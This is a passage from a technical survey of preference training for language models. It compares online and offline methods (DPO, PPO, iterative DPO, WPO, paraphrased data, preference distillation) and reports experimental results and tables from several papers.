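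XPO explores deliberately by adding a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference model, which pushes the policy towards less familiar ones. The offline fix of keeping chosen responses likely does the opposite. Offline training should be cautious about responses the data do not cover, because it cannot collect feedback on them as online training can. XPO's guarantee does not require the reference model to have good coverage.

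In a small test, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. XPO scored 29.4 percent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 percent for ordinary iterative DPO. They caution that such scores can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so the test does not establish a gain.

Some exploration bonuses do not encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine a common type, which favours reward models that predict a high score for the best achievable policy. They prove that under the usual KL penalty, this bonus does not change the resulting policies. Under several other penalties, it favours responses that the reference model already gives often. Their corrected bonus explicitly favours responses that the reference model rarely gives.

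Exploration also requires computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the judgements a learner needs separately from the responses it generates. A learner can keep the number of judgements low without good coverage. But when the policy space is large and the best response is hidden among many others, it still has to generate roughly C responses to find it, up to a limit set by β. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many candidates and asks for judgements only on pairs whose features differ enough from those already judged. The number of judgements therefore does not depend on C, although the amount of computation does. They also prove that changing the training loss, as XPO does, cannot in general save both judgements and computation.

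Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner needs no bonus if it compares responses from its current best policy with responses from the reference model. The learner's total shortfall then grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. However, their bound also contains the factor exp(1/β), the limit mentioned earlier on how much the best policy can raise a response's probability. This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Plain sampling is therefore efficient when the target is close to the reference model, which is consistent with Xie and colleagues' result even though the two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions.

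Experiments on tasks with checkable answers show the same limit. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models could perform every skill separately but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. A modest number of worked examples made complete solutions possible, and training then brought large gains. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that correct rewards can also overcome this limit if they are frequent enough to guide a model step by step to behaviour it almost never shows at first. A preference label on two complete answers gives much less guidance because it does not show which part of an answer was good.

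### Where real models differ

Real preference training departs from these assumptions. A linear softmax policy has fixed features, whereas training a language model usually changes the features too. Foster and colleagues point out that the linear case corresponds to training only a model's last layer, and cite some evidence that larger updates behave similarly. Kim and colleagues also assume that some setting of the weights matches the target exactly, that each round finds the best fit to its batch, and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. They derive their offline minimum for a deliberately unfavourable starting model, so an ordinary dataset may do much better. Coverage also doesn't explain everything, since offline training lagged behind online training in one experiment even when both used data with the same coverage.

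Kim and colleagues assume that the judge is always faithful to the true preferences and that prompts come from the same distribution in training and evaluation, which rules out rater shift and prompt shift. The assumption about the judge matters most for what a model learns. With an imperfect judge, they note, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead of the true ones. Better coverage would only reduce the number of labels needed to reach that result.

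## Do models trained on their own fresh answers do better?

Models trained on their own fresh answers do better in most experiments. This is puzzling because online and offline methods often learn from the same human labels. The online method's reward model learns about human preferences only from those labels, so its scores for new responses add no information about what people want. *The Importance of Online Data* notes that earlier work treated the two methods as equivalent for this reason.

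*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument precise using the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing data can lose information but never add any. The paper also proves that both methods arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, training finds the exact optimum, and the model can represent the best policy. Any gap between the methods must therefore come from real training not meeting these conditions.

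### The same labels and the same loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated this puzzle directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's two sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and votes from Chat Arena, a platform where volunteers compare chatbots. To get a known standard of quality, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels, treated its judgements as the true preferences, and used it to relabel every pair of responses.

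The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs. The online method trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to judge new responses from the policy. Both methods used the same starting model, prompts and IPO loss. The offline policy had more accurate labels because they came directly from the large model, while the online policy's labels came from a smaller model trained to imitate it.

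The large model then compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy. The researchers compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so neither method could look better merely because its policy had moved further from that model. They tried many learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline method but only one configuration for the online method. They did not equalize computation, and online training uses more.

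Quality rose and then fell with both methods as the policy moved away from its starting point. At equal divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Their lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness.

### Tests of five explanations

One possible explanation is that an online run covers a greater variety of responses than a stored dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Shuffling the pairs kept the same coverage, but the results were little better than with ordinary offline training. The original order seems to matter because it keeps the responses close to what the policy would write at that point in training.

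Chat Arena was a partial exception, as the shuffled pairs there came much closer to the online result. Performance stayed level under mild shuffling and dropped only when the order was thoroughly mixed, so the data can lag somewhat behind the policy without doing harm. Using shuffled online data doesn't avoid the work of online training, because producing it requires a full online run.

Another possibility is that the stored responses were poor. To test this, the researchers generated new pairs with the final online policies and had the large model label them. Offline training on these much better responses improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs with a larger contrast in quality, generated by policies from two stages of the online run, did not help either. Results did improve when the starting model generated at least one response in each pair. For offline training, a response's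 closeness to the model's own output seems to matter more than its quality.

A policy's accuracy at ranking responses had little relation to the quality of what it wrote. A policy can rank two responses by how much training has raised the probability of each. Offline policies peaked at about 70 percent accuracy, while the online method's preference models ranked 70 to 90 percent of their training pairs correctly. That greater accuracy could help explain why the online method wins, but online policies themselves ranked fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly and still wrote better responses than the offline ones. Chosen responses lost probability under both methods, more sharply under the offline one.

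Another experiment used a loss that only imitates the winning response in each pair. Online training still did better, except on Chat Arena, where offline training did about as well or slightly better. With this loss, training on shuffled online data worked as well as online training. The harm from shuffling may therefore depend on using losses that also lower the probability of rejected responses.

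Finally, Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of three tasks, so coverage may explain more of the difference in larger models. They concluded that on-policy sampling matters in itself, but did not establish why. They did not test the best models of 2024, and their largest policy is small by current standards.

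### When the judge knows more than the dataset

The puzzle disappears if the online judge has knowledge from elsewhere. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, also from 2024, the offline policies learned from stored human labels, while a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the online policies' responses. The policies were versions of PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in that family. Human raters then compared the results without relying on either set of labels:

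| Task | Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online quality (1–5) | Offline quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summaries | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

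SLiC is another preference loss, which falls to zero once the gap in log ratios is large enough. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 54 to 99 comparisons per row, so they may be imprecise, but the direction is clear. When raters chose among summaries from four models, they picked the online DPO summary 58 percent of the time. The other three models used offline DPO, RLHF, and a version of RLHF whose reward model was trained on AI labels.

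Models trained with online DPO wrote longer responses, and raters often favour longer ones. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped the summaries by length. Within each group, those from online DPO still scored higher than those from the other methods.

The results also depend on the judge. When PaLM 2-XS itself supplied the online labels, human raters gave the summaries an average score of 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. With a judge no larger than the policy, fresh responses did no better than stored pairs with human labels, and the score of 3.95 required the larger judge. The main comparison therefore measures the combined effect of fresh responses and a different judge. Still, training with the small judge roughly matched offline DPO without using the dataset's human preference labels.

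### PPO against DPO

Most RLHF systems of this period trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Comparisons of PPO with offline DPO differ in the training algorithm as well as in whether the responses are fresh or stored.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, with both methods on the same preference data. Over five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It did better on every dataset, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. By skill, the average differences were:

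| Skill | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's safety gain over DPO comes entirely from one dataset, the Chat Arena votes. After training on it, the PPO model scored 79.4 on safety and the DPO model 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on average. PPO-trained models were much more likely to work through reasoning problems step by step, which may explain their gains on reasoning.

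In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the choice of dataset affected average scores far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. With DPO, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) adds iterative DPO to the comparison, using Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response over offline DPO's in 42 percent of cases and offline DPO's in 30 percent, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO's lead shrank to 36 percent versus 28 percent.

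On a separate safety dataset, training on fresh answers made the model safer but less helpful. Offline DPO produced safe responses 71.8 percent of the time and scored −1.62 for helpfulness. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised the share of safe responses to 99.9 percent but lowered the helpfulness score to −2.96. PPO, from the same starting model, produced 99.6 percent safe responses and scored 4.47 for helpfulness.

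PPO can also make a model worse. On introductory programming problems, a basic version cut the share of problems solved within five attempts from 38.6 to 18.0 percent. Adding larger batches, normalized training signals and a slowly updated reference model raised the share to 44.4 percent. If developers compare a carefully tuned method with a default version of its rival, the difference in results may therefore be due more to tuning than to online data.

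### How fresh do the answers need to be?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested this question most directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They varied how often the model that writes the training responses received the latest weights. It received them after every update in fully online training, and every 5, 10 or 100 updates in what they call semi-online training. In offline training it never received them, so the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote every response.

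They trained some models on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and others on prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives percentages of correct answers for Math500, a mathematics test, and win rates or scores for the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

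| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
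| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline training helped on every test, but fresher responses helped considerably more. On Math500, waiting 100 updates did not measurably hurt performance, since the online and semi-online models differed by about as much as the standard errors. On chat, waiting 5 or 10 updates gave most of the benefit, though Arena-Hard scores were lower at 10. Waiting 100 updates made chat training unstable with the team's settings. The results for short delays agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that mild shuffling did no harm. A developer can let the data lag a little in order to generate many responses in parallel.

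Here the offline model's data had no initial response shift, and the same checker or reward model judged the responses in every version. The gap must therefore arise mainly during training, as the policy moves away from the model that generated its data. Kim and colleagues' summarization experiment fits this pattern.

Training on fresh responses did not protect skills that the prompts left out. The model trained online on chat prompts alone fell from 47.4 to 35.0 percent on Math500, and from 23.7 to 15.0 percent on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts, with a reliable check for the mathematics, prevented the loss. That model scored 57.3 percent on Math500 and had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 65.6 percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

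### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues looked for an explanation of online training's advantage that would hold even when the reward model has no outside knowledge. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same human-labelled pairs to train both the policy and the reward model. In the online version, the starting model wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on those pairs. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed roughly constant when they used smaller fractions of the dataset, and a second pass of offline training did not close it.

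One explanation is that judging a response can be simpler than writing a good one. For example, if people prefer any five-word summary that contains the word "Friday", a reward model only has to learn to look for that word, while the policy has to learn how likely each word should be at every point in the summary.

For example, suppose the reference model chooses each word from a vocabulary of ten, all equally likely, and the best policy under the penalized objective makes summaries with "Friday" 20 times as likely relative to the others. That policy must give "Friday" these probabilities:

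| Position in the summary | "Friday" has not yet appeared | "Friday" has already appeared |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 23% | – |
| Second word | 27% | 10% |
| Third word | 33% | 10% |
| Fourth word | 43% | 10% |
| Fifth word | 69% | 10% |

The probability of the word rises as the chances to use it run out, then returns to normal once it appears. DPO has to learn this pattern directly from the preference pairs. RLHF uses the pairs to learn the simpler rule for judging answers, then learns the pattern by trial and error, which requires computation but no more human labels.

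The proof for the ideal case assumes that the reward model and policy can express the same functions, but one function can still be easier to learn than the other. Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Online training therefore searches mainly among policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all policies. The difference should vanish with unlimited labels, because enough data would determine the full policy.

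Two results support this account. Ordinary reward models ranked unseen pairs more accurately than policies trained to act as reward models, even when both had the same starting point and training data. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as larger ones at choosing the best of several summaries, so judging summaries seems fairly simple.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the online advantage would disappear when writing a summary is hardly more complicated than judging one. With two-word summaries, a round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To judge summaries by this metric, a reward model must in effect have learned the reference summary for each post, and a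 model that has learned it can simply write it out. Online training didn't improve the score in this test, but another pass of offline training did slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

The result of the two-word test could also be explained by the short responses, which give a policy fewer ways to produce text outside the data. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain this way. An extra online round did help in an experiment with normal-length summaries from the starting model and labels from GPT-4o.

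### How the explanations fit together

*The Importance of Online Data* uses coverage theorems to argue that the gap comes from drift, since offline DPO cannot measure the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Drift contributes but cannot be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues found that online training did better even at equal divergence, and Swamy and colleagues found the same when both methods used the same regularizer.

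Swamy and colleagues also considered whether fresh samples help only by making the optimization easier, as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier without changing its answer. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO and saw almost no improvement. This is evidence against a benefit from more samples alone. But the added samples came from the same stage of training as the others, so the experiment did not test whether it helps to draw new samples as the policy changes.

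An easier-to-learn judge doesn't seem to be the full explanation. If it were, a policy should do well on any large set of pairs labelled by that judge. Tang and colleagues' shuffled data used labels from the online run's own judge and still worked poorly on most datasets. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline models also learned from the same judge as their online models. In both cases, the judge's labels helped much more when the responses were close to what the policy was currently writing.

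Fresh responses alone are not enough either. They brought no gain under ROUGE-L, where the reward model had no simple rule to apply to new summaries, and no gain over offline DPO when PaLM 2-XS was the judge. The two explanations seem to work together, with fresh sampling selecting the responses on which the policy needs correction and a judge that generalizes well supplying that correction.

Swamy and colleagues' results also show how much the origin of the stored responses matters. Their original dataset contained summaries from many models. When the starting model wrote the offline pairs instead and GPT-4o labeled them, the first online round no longer beat offline DPO. A later round, using responses from the updated policy, still brought an improvement. Matching the data to the starting model can thus remove part of the gap between online and offline training, but not the part that develops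 during training. In *Beyond Online Sampling*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose paraphrasing stored responses to resemble the model's own output while keeping them correct, which updates the data without live preference sampling.

### Do people see the same improvement?

Guo and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare the final models. The other comparisons above rely on benchmarks or automatic judges. Tang and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the large model's preferences, so their judge was correct by definition. Their results are good evidence about learning from a known standard, but not about whether users would notice the difference.

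Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro for automatic evaluation and found that it matched human preferences in 69 to 72 percent of pairs, depending on the task. If its errors were random, they would make real differences between models look smaller. For example, a model that people preferred 66 percent of the time would win only about 56 percent of comparisons under a judge with 70 percent accuracy.

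Judge errors are more serious when they mostly favour one model. Suppose people have no overall preference between two models, and the judge disagrees with them on 30 percent of pairs. If every disagreement favours the online model, its measured win rate will be 80 percent. Online training makes this bias more likely, because it rewards responses that its own judge scores highly, and the judge used for evaluation may share the same biases. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, responses generally grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The team used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to keep, and AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for length, but neither adjustment removes other shared biases.

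The choice of judge also affects how large the improvement appears. On AlpacaEval 2, Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO model won 83.1 percent of comparisons under an older version of GPT-4 and 62.8 percent under GPT-4o. Its lead over offline DPO was 30 points with the first judge and 23 with the second. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, a reward model not used in training scored offline DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. When GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset, the three won 55, 55 and 57 percent of the time.

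The judges mostly agree on which method is better but disagree on by how much. The mathematics results don't depend on a judge's opinion, because a program compared each answer with a known solution. On Math500, the online method led by about five points. For open-ended answers, Guo and colleagues' human ratings are the strongest evidence here of a benefit to people. However, their 2024 study used a small model with a much larger one as its judge, and tested the small model on the kinds of prompt it had trained on.

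## When is a fixed dataset as good, or nearly so?

A model can learn from its own answers only if some of them are good, so a weak model may learn more from a dataset that includes stronger models' answers than from its own attempts. Developers can also adapt stored data to the model being trained, which recovers part of the benefit of fresh sampling at lower cost.

### Two rounds of training in four orders

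Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared stored answers with a model's own answers, using three small models from 2023 and 2024. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training at Meta, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only learned to imitate chat responses.

Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with either stored pairs or its own pairs in each round. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answered about 64,000 prompts. For its own pairs, the model answered the same prompts twice at the start of the round. PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs, including the stored ones, so the two kinds of data differed only in their answers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

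| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored | Stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained more from its own answers (9.45 points) than from stored ones (3.14), while Zephyr gained more from stored answers (12.65) than from its own (5.58). Zephyr scored lower after two rounds on its own answers than after one round on stored answers. It did best when trained on stored answers first and then on its own.

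Phi-2 got worse after training on its own answers and barely improved with stored ones. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 5 percent has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. Most of the differences for Phi-2 are therefore too small to mean much.

The experiment may understate the benefit of fresh sampling, because each model wrote only two answers per prompt. If one in 20 of a model's answers is good, the chance of getting at least one good answer is about 10 percent with two samples and about 34 percent with eight. Zhang and colleagues, who studied rewriting stored answers, used chat datasets with five samples per prompt. They say that with fewer samples, the chosen and rejected responses would have been too close in quality.

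### Diverse answers first, better answers later

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference training into two stages. At first, a model has learned little about what the judge prefers and rarely produces a good answer, so it needs diverse examples. Once it can produce good answers, it benefits more from high-quality data, which its own samples can now provide. On this account, Phi-2 stayed in the first stage, Llama-3 began in the second, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second after a round of training on stored answers.

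To separate the effect of these qualities from that of who wrote the answers, the study also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but GPT-4 Turbo rated them higher in quality than the stored pairs. In the first round they added only 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers. After a round of training on stored data, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more stored data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers.

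The result supports the idea that a model's needs change during training, but the evidence for diversity as the cause is weaker. The researchers measured diversity by the difference between the model's log probabilities for the two responses in a pair, which doesn't show how varied the whole dataset is. In addition, UltraFeedback pairs the highest-rated of four answers with one of the others, so its pairs probably differ more in quality than two samples from one model. Zephyr may have learned more from UltraFeedback because the comparisons were clearer.

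Answer quality doesn't fully explain the second-stage results either. Llama-3 scored 24.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, and Zephyr scored 20.8 percent after its first round on stored data, so Llama-3's answers were probably at least as good as Zephyr's. Zephyr still gained more from training on its own answers than on Llama-3's, at least on the length-adjusted measure. Without that adjustment, both versions of Zephyr scored about 37 percent. How close the training answers are to the model's own output may therefore matter as well as their quality, as Tang and colleagues' experiments suggested.

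### A test for choosing the data

To find out which stage a model is in, the judge compares each of two answers from the model with each of two stored answers to the same prompt. If the stored answers win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should train on stored data, and otherwise on the model's own answers. With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3 percent as much compute as one pass of DPO over the full dataset.

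Before any training, the models' own answers won 62 percent of comparisons for Llama-3, 40 percent for Zephyr and 23 percent for Phi-2. After a round of training on stored data, Zephyr's share rose to 66 percent. For the other two models tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, stored data always did better. With three starting points for each of the five models, the test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases. Many of the differences were small, however, and Pythia's win rate never reached 3 percent. The one error came after Zephyr had trained on its own answers. Its answers then won 58 percent of comparisons, but another round of training on them added only 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for stored data.

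With the SLiC loss, the test missed a much more serious failure. After a round of training on stored data, Llama-3's own answers won 66 percent of comparisons, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9 to 12.7 percent. Comparing answers does not show whether the training itself might be unstable.

The test also measures only quality, whereas under the two-stage account, diversity matters most at first. GPT-4 Turbo preferred random answers from the Llama-3 pairs to the chosen stored answers 59 percent of the time. Yet in its first round Zephyr gained less than half as much from the Llama-3 pairs as from the stored pairs, so a developer choosing between the two datasets by answer quality would have picked the worse one.

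### Where the good answers lie

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) find in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh sampling matters most when the starting model rarely gives the best answers. Offline training can work just as well when the model already gives them often.

One study tested when fresh responses help, using artificial tasks in which a response's true quality was known because it depended only on length. In one task, shorter was always better, so the model had to move far from its usual output. In another, the best length was the dataset average, which the model already produced often. The researchers trained with PPO and varied how many responses they collected before drawing new ones from the updated model. Fresher responses gave better results on the first task and made almost no difference on the second.

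A third version of the experiment used preference data in which 95 percent of the responses had been shortened, so the data contained many good short answers that the starting model seldom gave. DPO on new samples still beat offline DPO, as it had on the first task. When the best length was average, all the methods performed about equally.

These findings seem to conflict with the results for Zephyr and Phi-2, which rarely gave good answers and yet did better with stored data. The difference may be that lengths vary from one sample to the next, so a model can always find a somewhat shorter response and move towards it step by step. A weak chat model, however, may write two poor answers and learn little from the judge's choice between them. Stored answers from a stronger model can then provide examples it would hardly ever produce itself.

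Who wrote the stored answers also matters. In Tajwar and colleagues' test on realistic instructions, the starting model had written the stored answers itself, so the data contained nothing beyond its own abilities. Sampling more often from the updated model improved the results.

Fixed data is most likely to match fresh sampling when the model already gives good answers and has little left to improve, or when it hardly ever gives good answers but the dataset contains them. Fresh sampling can help most in between, when the model occasionally gives good answers and training can make them common.

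Using answers from different models can also help keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely during training, as they did in the cases of displacement described earlier. Tajwar and colleagues saw the chosen responses become less likely when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs from a single model, but more likely when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from several models. They attribute this to the larger model and to the greater difference in meaning between, say, a GPT-4 answer and a GPT-3.5 answer.

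### Weighting the stored pairs

The simplest way to adapt a fixed dataset is to give more weight to pairs that the model might have written itself. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a thought experiment. Suppose the model repeatedly generated pairs of answers, and a developer kept only the pairs that already had a label in the dataset. Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x), the product of the model's probabilities for the two responses. Multiplying each pair's DPO loss by this product would therefore imitate on-policy training without generating any text.

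Probabilities of whole responses are too small and vary too much to use as weights, so WPO uses a geometric average over the tokens. It also corrects for prompts on which the model is less certain. For example, suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected probability of a token it samples is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. WPO divides each token's probability by this number, so the first token scores 1.30 and the second 0.37. A response in which every token scores 0.37 has a weight of 0.37. A pair of such responses counts 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.14 times as much as a pair whose responses both have a weight of one.

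DPO already computes the model's probabilities for the stored responses, so the weighting adds almost no computation. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighting raised the average length-adjusted win rate over five runs from 20.6 to 24.4 percent for a Mistral 7B model, and from 28.2 to 33.8 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, hardly changed.

The thought experiment does not apply exactly to per-token averages, because they are not the probabilities with which the model would sample a response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that WPO does not correctly adjust for off-policy data, but finds that it still consistently improves on DPO. Song describes several related methods, including one that weights individual tokens instead of whole pairs.

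Weighting cannot add answers that the dataset lacks. When Zhou and colleagues added the models' own outputs to the data, unweighted DPO reached 37.9 percent for Mistral and 44.2 percent for Llama-3, well above WPO on stored data alone. Weighting the mixed data raised these figures to 42.0 and 45.8 percent.

### Rewriting stored answers

Before each round, Zhang and colleagues have the current model paraphrase both responses in every stored pair. The model is instructed to keep the content, and each pair keeps its original label. The method assumes that style largely determines how likely the model is to write a response and that content largely determines how good the response is. If so, paraphrasing should make the data resemble the model's own output without changing which response is better.

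The method needs two new responses per pair and no new judgements. Fresh sampling for mathematics needed nearly eight responses per usable pair, because each pair must contain one right and one wrong solution. A model that solves a problem half the time needs three attempts on average to produce one of each, while one that solves it 90 percent of the time needs about ten.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, after one round with each kind of data:

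| Test | Model | Start | Stored | Rewritten | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 41.3 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 74.4 | 73.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B | 20.9 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 34.6 |

In mathematics, rewriting did about as well as fresh sampling. In the chat experiments, Mistral and Llama-3 each used stored answers from the other. Mistral, the weaker model at the start, did better with Llama-3's answers than with its own, even before rewriting. Llama-3 did best with its own. Sun and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern.

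Fresh sampling moved ahead of rewriting in later rounds, though each experiment was run only once, so small differences may be due to chance. After two rounds on mathematics, fresh sampling led by 1.5 points for Mistral and 2.0 for Llama-3. In a two-round chat experiment with Llama-3 that used a stronger judge for the fresh answers, fresh sampling reached 50.3 percent and rewriting 45.9 percent. Rewriting can change the style of old answers, but it doesn't produce the answers the improved model would now give.

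Paraphrasing also introduces errors. Llama-3 kept the final answer in 91 percent of the correct solutions it rewrote, while Mistral did so in only 78 percent. A program can detect a changed final answer in mathematics, but an altered fact in a chat answer would be harder to notice.

### Distilling a preference model

Another approach keeps the responses and improves the labels. Zhang's preference distillation first trains a separate preference model on the stored pairs. It then replaces each all-or-nothing label with a weighted average of that label and the preference model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the chosen response. With equal weights, an estimate of 70 percent gives a new target of 85 percent. As in Fisch and colleagues' method, training then aims for a finite gap, and close calls have less influence than clear ones.

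The separate model is useful even though it is trained only on the same pairs, because it is less able to memorize errors. When Zhang trained on randomly flipped labels, a policy memorized all of them, while a preference model built on the same network did no better than chance. This fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing.

Zhang compared the methods using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, with a larger reward model as the standard of quality. The iterative version sampled eight answers per prompt over three rounds. These are average win rates against the starting model's answers and the dataset's chosen ones:

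| Method | Training hours | Original labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Preference distillation | 1.55 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Zhang calls distillation comparable to iterative training, but with the original labels it closed only about half of the gap. The ranking of the methods changed when many labels were wrong. Iterative DPO uses a preference model to select the best and worst of the new answers and treats those selections as certain, so a poor preference model introduces errors in every round. With 45 percent of the labels wrong, iterative DPO left the policy worse than before training. Training on new answers is therefore risky when the preference model is based on unreliable labels.

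### Mixing stored and fresh answers

Developers can also collect new answers only where they are likely to help. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, train a small additional model to estimate where the policy and the stored data are poorly matched. Their method samples new answers there and adjusts the weights of the stored and new data. It needed 42 percent fewer new judgements than standard online methods.

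*InCo-DPO* (2025) combines on-policy and off-policy text within a single response by having one source continue text from the other. Developers can adjust the mix to balance the higher quality of off-policy text against on-policy text's closer match to the model being trained. With a Gemma-2 model and ordinary DPO, the method reached a win rate of 60.8 percent on Arena-Hard, and its data gave better results than purely on-policy or off-policy data.

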